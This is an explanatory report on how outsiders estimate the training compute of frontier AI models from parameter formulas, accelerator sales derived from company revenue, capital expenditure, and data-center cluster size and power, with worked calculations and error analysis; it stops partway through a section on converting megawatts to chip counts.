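# Estimating frontier AI training compute from hardware and infrastructure purchases

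## Training compute and why outsiders must infer it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on a large body of data. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers run these operations on AI chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

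Several leading developers no longer publish the details behind their training compute. Outsiders therefore estimate it from things that are harder to hide, such as chip sales, the size and power supply of data centers, and orders for network equipment and fiber.

Two correct totals for the same model can differ because what counts as training compute is partly a matter of convention. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts computation that contributes to the abilities of the most advanced models. If a developer has a model write 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes failed experiments and safety tests. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, uses a narrower rule. Its main figure covers pretraining, the long first pass over the data, and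 fine-tuning goes in a separate column.

### Two ways to calculate it

Someone who knows a model's design can count the operations directly. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) costs about 4 more. Hence:

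training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this omission is small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a detailed calculation.

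The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

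A small model from the European Commission's guidelines shows how the formulas meet. It has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The guidelines give no hardware for it, so suppose that the developer used 500 H100s for 4.4 days (380,000 seconds) at 40% utilization:

500 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 380,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

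The match is by construction. An outsider who knew the right chips and dates, but only that utilization was between 30% and 50%, would get an estimate anywhere from 5.6 to 9.4 × 10^22. Using the 8-bit peak speed for a run that used 16-bit numbers would double the estimate.

With real models, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, according to earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite. One exception is a language model in the European Commission's guidelines that has about a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilization. By the parameter formula, a model that size would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model on the same list. Perhaps utilization was far lower than 50%, or the chips were also doing other work during those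 hours. Chip-hours are better evidence of how long hardware was busy than of how much arithmetic went into the model.

### Why closed models resist the count

The parameter formula requires two numbers, and outsiders generally have neither for closed models (those whose developers keep the design private). Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, reports that parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations are no longer public for several of the most compute-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stanford HAI also called the whole industry systemically opaque about training compute in its account of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

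One fallback is to infer compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of benchmark score against training compute for models whose compute is public, then uses it to estimate a closed model's compute from its score. When Epoch AI tested the method on known values it had hidden, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by up to a factor of 5 within the 90% range. The method does not suit reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also gain from extra computation while they answer. It also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, because better training methods achieve the same score with less compute. Researchers can't use these estimates to study whether compute produces ability, because the method is based on the assumption that it does.

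The remaining option is to estimate compute from hardware. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours, working from known details of the previous model and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch describes xAI's statements as often vague. If the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's figure for the run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 57%, a little above Epoch's typical range. Using some 8-bit arithmetic would explain the higher utilization, as would an error in the estimated hours.

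Estimates become scarcer after early 2025. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but eight have no figure, including o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier model of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either nobody had trained a model that large or nobody outside could document it, and the second seems at least as likely. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of Epoch's capability index, and both companies are on Stanford's list of non-disclosers.

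### Who wants the number

Forecasters want training compute figures because compute has tracked benchmark performance fairly well and its inputs are easier to project than AI ability is. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run of each future year from investment in the cluster, computing speed per dollar of hardware, and the duration of the run. Its median projection is around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question on whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Whoever settles it will probably have to rely on outside estimates because the exact figures are often proprietary.

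Regulators want to know how much compute a model was trained with because some of their rules depend on it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Providers estimate the compute themselves, and the Commission asks for accuracy within 30%. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

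A regulator can demand information that a forecaster cannot, but it still has to check what it receives. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for these checks, partly because it reveals less about a model's design and partly because cloud companies could confirm how many chips a developer had. Precision matters most for models near the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error well within the permitted 30% would be enough to change whether it falls under the rule. Epoch lists another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

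### From a purchase to a training run

Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses peak speed in 8-bit operations. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled.

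Between a sale and a trained model lie several steps, and chips drop out at each of them. A buyer has to install the chips and switch them on. Only some of the installed chips are available to a given laboratory, whether it owns or rents them. The laboratory assigns part of its fleet to research and development (R&D) and much of the rest to inference, which means running finished models for customers. Within R&D, most of the compute seems to go to experiments and other work outside the final training run, the run or runs that produce the released model. The chips that remain turn into FLOP at some utilization over some length of time. As a product:

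training compute = chips sold (in H100e) × share installed × share available to the laboratory × share assigned to R&D × share assigned to the final run × peak speed of an H100 × utilization × time

The table follows one hypothetical training run through these steps. The starting stock of 20 million H100e is Epoch AI's estimate, and the one-tenth assigned to the laboratory is close to the low end of what Epoch thinks OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The other factors are placeholders.

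| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide | | 20 million H100e |
| Installed and running | × 0.9 | 18 million H100e |
| Available to one laboratory | × 0.1 | 1.8 million H100e |
| Assigned to R&D | × 0.5 | 900,000 H100e |
| Assigned to the final training run | × 0.2 | 180,000 H100e |
| Turned into FLOP | × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 40% × 90 days | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Because the factors are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same proportion. If the final run used a tenth of the R&D chips rather than a fifth, the estimate halves, no matter how well the sales are known. Suppose six of the factors could each be off by 1.5 times in either direction. If all six errors push the estimate in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 11. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical combined error is a factor of about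 2.7. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because one remark by a chief executive may be the source for both the number of chips and the length of the run.

The shares must also all describe the period of the training run, and a model is released some months after the spending that produced it. When Epoch AI compares companies' R&D compute with their final runs, it matches each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. Mismatched units can cause a smaller error. If H100e are calculated from 8-bit performance, multiplying them by the H100's 16-bit speed gives the right answer only if the other chips gain as much from 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 does.

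### Three uses of a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that outsiders cannot observe. Purchases and infrastructure can serve as proxies for training compute in three ways, each requiring a different amount of information.

An upper limit on a run's training compute requires less information than other estimates. Setting every unknown share to 1 gives the most compute that the run could have used with that hardware in that time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of late 2025 could complete over 20 such runs each month. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so a claim that someone had trained a model there in a month with ten times that much compute would be false. The capacity figure does not show whether anyone used the site for a single large run.

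A best estimate of a particular run's compute needs every factor in the chain, including those that companies keep most secret. Epoch AI gives its lowest confidence grade to estimates based mostly on credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time, and cites GPT-4 as an example. That grade means there is a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 31 of the estimate.

Growth is often easier to estimate than level, because factors that stay constant cancel when one year is divided by another. If a laboratory always gets a tenth of the world's chips, an analyst can estimate the growth in its supply without knowing that share. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using this figure as the growth rate of compute per training run requires assuming that the shares, utilization and duration all stayed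 constant. But Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which would not show up in a count of chips.

The choice of unit also affects how fast computing capacity appears to grow. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, neither of which H100e measures.

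Cloud rental prices can show how fast training costs are growing, but they overstate what large developers spend. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of frontier runs in two ways, first from hardware depreciation plus energy and then from public rental prices. The two methods gave almost the same yearly growth, 2.4-fold and 2.5-fold respectively. For individual models, the rental method gave costs about twice as high on average, since large developers mostly own their chips or rent them on private terms.

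## Accelerator sales: from revenue to installed computing power

Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, but listed companies have to publish their revenue. The first estimate in the table above, 20 million H100e sold worldwide, therefore starts from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates each designer's sales separately and adds them up. Nvidia sells the most and has the most informative accounts.

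### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports the revenue of its data-center division, which sells all its mainstream AI chips but not its gaming or self-driving-car chips. Epoch AI first subtracts networking revenue (switches, cables and similar equipment). The remaining "compute" revenue has been 80–85% of the division's total in recent years. Epoch then subtracts 1–5% of compute revenue to exclude software and cloud rental.

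Epoch next splits the revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, so Epoch relies on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They reported, for example, that Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to estimate the number of chips sold, and multiplies that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

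The quarter that ended in October 2025 is a good example because most of the inputs have supporting evidence. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports data-center revenue of $51.2 billion, of which $43.0 billion was compute. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud leaves $41.7 billion in hardware revenue. Hopper chips' share of this is assumed to be 5%. According to Epoch AI, the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, brought in two-thirds of Blackwell revenue that quarter, and the table attributes the rest to the older B200. Prices are the geometric means of Epoch's ranges. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, roughly the ratio of its peak 8-bit speed to the H100's.

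| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $43,200 | 613,000 | 1.53 million |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 355,000 | 0.89 million |
| Hopper | $2.1 billion | $25,600 | 82,000 | 0.08 million |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million | 2.5 million |

The total rises to 2.8 million H100e if every price is at the low end of Epoch's range and falls to 2.2 million if every price is at the high end. Using the wrong kind of price causes a larger error. An analyst who applied Hopper's average price of about $25,000 to all the Blackwell chips would count 1.6 million of them instead of 970,000. One who used the $51,000–55,000 per chip that Apple reportedly paid for complete B300 racks would count about 750,000.

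Assuming the wrong mix of chip models also distorts the estimate. An older Epoch AI estimate, covering sales up to mid-2024, treated everything Nvidia had sold since 2023 as H100s. This caused little error because nearly all sales then were Hopper chips. For the quarter in the table, the same assumption gives 1.6 million H100e, about a third too low, because a dollar spent on Blackwell buys around 50% more peak speed than a dollar spent on Hopper.

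### How good the prices are

The best evidence on Hopper prices is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion by October 2025, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the same chips brought in about $126 billion, which would put the average closer to $30,000. Rounding and revenue from server parts could each explain part of the gap.

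Nvidia sells some of its chips inside finished servers, so its revenue includes other server parts. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. If Nvidia sold all its chips this way, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips by about 38%. Epoch AI thinks the actual error is much smaller because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, and it sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for this error.

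Estimates of Blackwell prices rely more on commercial analysts. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the price of a rack of 72 B200s at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Both figures include networking, which Nvidia records as separate revenue. A production cost of about $6,400 and a gross margin of 75–80% imply a lower price of $25,000–32,000, but this is for a B200 sold outside a rack. Epoch AI settled on $33,000–42,000 and describes its widening of the range as "somewhat unprincipled".

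Huang's disclosures also provide a check on the final counts. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips by October 2025, compared with Huang's 4 million. The two figures are close partly because Epoch had raised its Hopper prices in light of his figures. Blackwell is a better test. Huang said 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so his figure corresponds to 3 million chips. The model gives 2.54 million, 15% fewer. Dividing the model's Blackwell revenue by 3 million chips would give an average price of about $33,000, the bottom of Epoch's B200 range.

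Estimating chip sales from an outdated price can cause a large error, as in the case of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Cambricon publishes its unit sales, so Epoch AI can estimate prices from its revenue. The average price of its main AI chip rose from about 46,600 yuan in 2024 to 58,800 in 2025, perhaps because ByteDance, which bought most of the 2024 supply, had negotiated a discount. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would give 139,000 chips, whereas Epoch estimates 110,000 from the published unit sales.

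A change in Nvidia's accounts has made the calculation harder. Our World in Data (2026) reports that in the quarter ending April 2026 Nvidia replaced its five market categories with two and now divides data-center revenue by type of customer. Nvidia still gave the old split for that quarter, with $60.4 billion from compute and $14.8 billion from networking. If all the hardware revenue had come from B300s at Epoch's price, it would represent 1.4 million chips, or 3.4 million H100e.

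In its latest quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* attributes nearly $20 billion of sales to Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell. If compute had the same share of revenue as in April, compute sales excluding Rubin would equal about 4 million H100e at B300 prices. Converting Rubin sales to H100e requires Rubin's own price and speed, and a new generation's price is hardest to estimate in its first quarters on sale.

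### TPUs and Trainium: chips without a market price

Google designs its TPUs and pays Broadcom, a chip company, to turn the designs into finished chips. Until recently Google was the only direct customer, so TPUs had no public price, and Google does not disclose how many it buys. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's accounts instead. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion. Some of those chips were for other companies, such as Meta, so Epoch attributes around $12 billion to Google.

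To find a price, Epoch adds up what a TPU costs to make (the processor, its memory, the packaging and the remaining parts) and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The TPU v7, the newest version in the model, costs an estimated $4,600–5,500 to make. With a margin of about 60%, Google would pay around $12,000. This price is sensitive to the margin, since a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, in which case the same money would buy 50% more chips.

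The mix of TPU versions could be a larger source of error. At the prices Epoch AI uses, $1 billion buys 370,000 v5e chips or 83,000 v7 chips. Google and Broadcom disclose little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts, which readers cannot check. Since 2026, Google has also had outside buyers for TPUs, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its prices to reflect what they pay.

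Amazon's Trainium chips have no sales revenue to divide, because Amazon designs them for its own data centers and rents out access. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which describes an early version of Epoch's method, instead uses satellite images and company statements about two large Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic. It estimates 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at those sites by January 2026. Based on a guess that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, it estimates a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2–3 million.

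A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", well below the bottom of the range. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number and has lowered its estimate for the two campuses to about a million chips at the end of 2025. On those figures the campuses held nearly three-quarters of the total, so the error came more from the assumed share than from the count. Satellite images can support a minimum for the number of chips a company has, but they don't cover chips in buildings that nobody is watching. The mistake had little effect on the world total, since 1.1 million extra Trainium2 chips, each about two-thirds as fast as an H100, come to roughly 700,000 H100e.

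The evidence for the other designers varies. AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and ordinary server processors as one figure, which Epoch AI separates using a few remarks to investors, chiefly that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates to get 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow. The estimate implies about 800,000 chips, whereas the U.S. Commerce Department estimated 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch leaves out the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft and those of Intel and several start-ups, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

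### The world total and how fast it grows

When Epoch AI released the data in January 2026, it estimated that more than 15 million H100e had been sold. It later estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, over 10 million of them that year.

Most of the difference is probably timing. In January 2026, Nvidia's most recent accounts ended in October 2025. Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* show data-center revenue of $62.3 billion for the next quarter. By the method above, the part of that quarter that fell in 2025 adds about 2 million H100e, excluding other suppliers' late-2025 deliveries. "More than 15 million" was also a minimum. Changes in coverage explain very little. Epoch added Cambricon, but its 2024 and 2025 sales come to only about 35,000 H100e, and the correction to Trainium lowered the total.

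Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At the central rate, it doubles every seven months. The uncertainty compounds, so over three years the stock would grow 20-fold at the low end of the interval and 69-fold at the high end.

Growth in 2025 may have been slower than 3.3-fold. For the stock to grow at that rate and reach 20 million H100e by the end of the year, the industry would have had to sell about 14 million. If it sold only 10 million, the stock doubled. The long-run rate may also be slightly too high, because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and the chips missing from the early years make the starting point too low.

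Epoch AI gives most of its estimates for individual chips a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. These errors only partly cancel in the total. If Epoch overestimates Nvidia's prices, for example, its count will be too low in every quarter.

No comparable count was available for late 2026, but past trends allow a rough estimate. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 49 million H100e by the end of September 2026. If quarterly sales instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch has found since 2024, then starting from 2025 sales of 12 million, the stock would reach about 40 million. The lower figure seems more likely because it uses the more recent trend.

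### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI notes that under American accounting rules, Nvidia can report revenue only once it has delivered the chips, not when customers order them or promise to buy them. But the customer may be a server manufacturer or reseller that still has to build the chips into servers and ship them, so Nvidia can report revenue before the chips reach the data center that will use them.

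Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are online, but its evidence does not always fit that definition. Broadcom's revenue reflects what it has supplied, while the satellite images behind the first Trainium estimate were evidence of chips in use. Adding the two together therefore combines chips counted at slightly different stages between supply and use.

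The delay between sale and use matters because so much of the stock is new. If the industry sold 12 to 14 million H100e in 2025, with sales growing through the year, roughly 4 million were delivered in each of the last two quarters. Of the 20 million H100e in the stock at the end of the year, about 16 million would then be running with a one-quarter delay, and only about 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

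Nvidia says the delays are much shorter for its largest cloud customers, which got Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the first Blackwell systems, according to Tom's Hardware. If the delay were one month for every customer, more than 18 million H100e would be running, and with a two-month delay, more than 17 million. But the one-month figure comes from the vendor and covers its most experienced customers. Smaller buyers, or those waiting for a building or a power connection, probably take longer. The 90% installed share used in the earlier table corresponds to a delay of about six weeks, which is fairly optimistic.

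A constant delay between sale and use doesn't change the growth rate, but if delays lengthen, computing power in use grows more slowly than sales. This could happen if chip production outpaced data center construction, and it would not be visible in sales figures alone.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, so its total includes every chip sold since its data began. It puts a typical chip's lifespan at three to six years. At growth of 3.3-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 3% of the stock, and even scrapping every chip after two years would remove just 9%. If growth settled at 1.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old would make up about 30% of the stock, so ignoring retirement would cause a serious error.

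### What H100e hides

Epoch AI bases H100e on 8-bit speeds because it believes the leading laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for training and running models. The choice makes little difference for most chips because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so a chip's speed relative to an H100 stays the same.

Epoch AI accepts a chip's speed with either 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wide range of values and suit training better, or 8-bit integers, which developers mostly use to run finished models. It therefore counts the full speed of a chip that is fast only with integers, even though integer arithmetic is less useful for training. For some chips the figure is partly a guess. Huawei publishes no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, for example, so Epoch AI doubles the 16-bit speed.

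An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed as an H100, but this measure leaves out memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, so it can hold a larger share of a model and serve more users at once. The extra memory also raises the price, so if an analyst uses H100 prices for a quarter when customers mostly bought H200s, the count will be too high.

The price per H100e can vary widely between chips. The H20, which Nvidia made for China under U.S. export controls, sold for around $12,000, and its published performance rating is equivalent to about 0.15 H100e. Chinese buyers were therefore paying about $80,000 per H100e, three times what others paid for an actual H100. They did so partly because they could not buy anything better, and partly because the H20 had a lot of memory, which made it more useful for running models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

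Measured in H100e, 72 Blackwell chips with fast links in one rack count almost the same as 72 spread across nine separate servers, with a difference of about 10% in rated speed. The rack is considerably better for a large training run because its chips spend less time waiting for one another. This advantage appears at a later step of the estimate, as higher utilization. An analyst who uses one utilization figure for every H100e assumes that all chips have equally good connections and enough memory.

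### Capital expenditure as a looser indicator

Capital expenditure (capex) is the money a company spends on long-lived assets. A cloud company's capex includes accelerators, but also ordinary servers, storage, network equipment, land, buildings, generators and cooling. Amazon's also includes warehouses. Capex covers chips that never appear in anyone's sales figures, such as Trainium, and companies announce their spending plans in advance. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said it expected the five largest cloud and internet companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

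To convert capex into computing power, an analyst needs to know what share of it goes to accelerators, and companies seldom disclose this. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough comparison. In the year to October 2026, it sold about $194 billion of data-center products to its "hyperscale" customers, the large cloud and internet companies. That is about a quarter of the $800 billion, but the periods and lists of companies don't match exactly, and Nvidia's figure includes networking. The same companies also bought TPUs, AMD chips and chips of their own design, so the total share spent on accelerators was probably larger than Nvidia's.

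At $43,000 per accelerator, a $100 billion budget buys about 930,000 accelerators if 40% of it is spent on them, and about 1.4 million if 60% is. Higher memory or construction prices also raise capex without adding computing power. Capex also excludes computing power that a company rents under ordinary service contracts, because the spending on chips appears in the accounts of whoever bought them.

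Capex is a better measure of growth. Epoch AI used it as one way to estimate Google's TPU spending for 2025. Google's capex had risen by about 75% in a year, so Epoch raised the 2024 TPU figure of $7–7.5 billion in proportion, which gave $12–13 billion. The estimate from Broadcom's accounts was about $12 billion, and outside analysts estimated $11–13 billion. The method worked because TPUs kept roughly the same share of Google's spending. It would have failed in a year of unusually heavy construction or a shift towards Nvidia chips.

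Capex also leads computing power by a varying amount of time. A company usually buys chips within months before using them, but it starts paying for land, buildings and power connections a year or more earlier. When companies begin a wave of construction, capex therefore rises before computing power does. Later, as chips are installed in the finished buildings, computing power can grow faster than capex.

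Announcements precede installation by even longer. On the same earnings call, Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs between August 2026 and roughly July 2028, or 250,000 a quarter if spread evenly. An analyst who added all 2 million to Amazon's fleet on the day of the announcement would have counted some of them almost two years early.

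## Cluster size and power: the largest run a site could host

Sales and capex figures cover chips worldwide, but a training run uses chips at one site or a few. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected well enough to work on one training job, so a developer's largest cluster limits how much compute it can put into a run in a given time. Companies announce some of their clusters, and the largest are hard to hide because each needs as much electricity as a city.

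### Where a cluster ends

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, considered four ways to bound a cluster: by building, by campus, by a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or with no limit as long as the chips can train a large model together. They chose the campus, mainly because outsiders rarely know exact locations or network layouts. Epoch AI's newer data center database groups nearby buildings with a common owner or operator, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not they are networked together.

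Sources can differ on whether the hardware in a single building is one cluster or several. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in a cluster of 24,000 H100s, made up of eight groups in one building. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, treats the same system as interconnected clusters.

A cluster can also be much smaller than the campus around it. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, a SemiAnalysis report, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) describe the Microsoft campus in Iowa where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. They estimate that the cluster had about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, and believe that OpenAI used only two halls of one building, drawing about 19 MW.

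Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings on Microsoft's Arizona campus, one with H100s, one with H200s and two with Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, has 210,000 H100e. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the two estimates imply about 53,000 Blackwells and 77,000 older chips. A run on the Blackwells alone would have about 133,000 H100e. A run on all the chips would have the full 210,000 only if the software gave the faster chips more work. If every chip got an equal share, the Blackwells would spend much of their time waiting for the older chips, and the campus would perform like 130,000 H100s.

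Google's data centers in Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, are about an hour's drive apart. Epoch AI estimates that they had roughly 140,000 and 130,000 H100e in May 2026. The campus rule and the 10 km rule both count them as two sites, but if the fiber between them is good enough for joint training, they are one cluster of 270,000 H100e. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across several campuses. A boundary based on which chips can train a model together is therefore the most faithful to the idea of a cluster, but it requires network details that companies almost never publish.

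The ranking of clusters depends on whether we count single buildings, campuses or groups of linked campuses. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft's "Fairwater" design had the largest single buildings in November 2025, each with about 300 MW and over 150,000 Blackwell chips, or 375,000 H100e. The largest campus in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with almost 1.5 million H100e. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta ranks fifth by itself, but combined with its linked sister campus in Wisconsin it would have about 1.2 million H100e and rank second.

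### How fast clusters have grown

Pilz and colleagues collected 501 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, along with 225 older ones. To qualify, a system needed chips suited to AI training and at least 1% of the peak speed of the fastest system when it started. They ignored network quality, partly because an owner can upgrade the network for 10–20% of the system's cost. For growth rates, they used only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started.

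The 16-bit peak speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Power needs grew more slowly than speed, at 2.0-fold a year, because arithmetic per watt rose by about a third each year. In January 2019, the leading system with the highest power needs was Summit, a U.S. government machine that needed 13 MW. By March 2025, it was xAI's first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed an estimated 300 MW.

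The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes 43% of the H100s that Meta said it had, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It also includes fewer than 4% of Google's TPUs. The automated search looked for Nvidia's A100 and H100 by name, which may have biased the sample further towards Nvidia.

The growth rate depends only on the leading systems, so it would be wrong if the dataset lacked a leader, but not if it lacked only small systems. If the fastest system of 2025 was twice as fast as anything in the dataset, and the data for 2019 were complete, growth would be about 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If the missing leader was instead at the start of the period, growth would be about 2.2-fold. The published 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7 does not account for such errors.

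There is some evidence for each bias. Companies have become the main owners of large systems and report less than governments do, so the data for later years may be less complete. But Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and they think including these systems would probably have lowered the growth rate for the number of chips. The mix of owners also affects the overall growth rate, because company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold. The company rate is the relevant one for frontier models.

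Growth since then has been faster. Extending the 2.5-fold trend from the first Colossus in March 2025 gives about 980,000 H100e for late November 2026, and Colossus 2 has about 50% more. Epoch AI separately fitted a trend to the largest data center at each date since August 2024 and found 3.3-fold growth a year. When it randomly varied the sizes and dates to reflect their uncertainty, it got rates from 2.3 to 5.1, a range that includes 2.5, so the acceleration could be noise.

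### From megawatts to chips to FLOP

When a company announces a site's power supply but not its chips, an analyst can estimate one from the other. Pilz and colleagues calculate a cluster's peak power as follows:

power = chip wattage × number of chips × server overhead × facility overhead

Chip wattage is the power rating on the data sheet, 700 W for an H100. Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory, storage and switches around the accelerators. Facility overhead covers cooling and losses in power conversion. Engineers call it power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. Solved for the number of chips:

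number of chips = power ÷ (chip wattage × server overhead × facility overhead)

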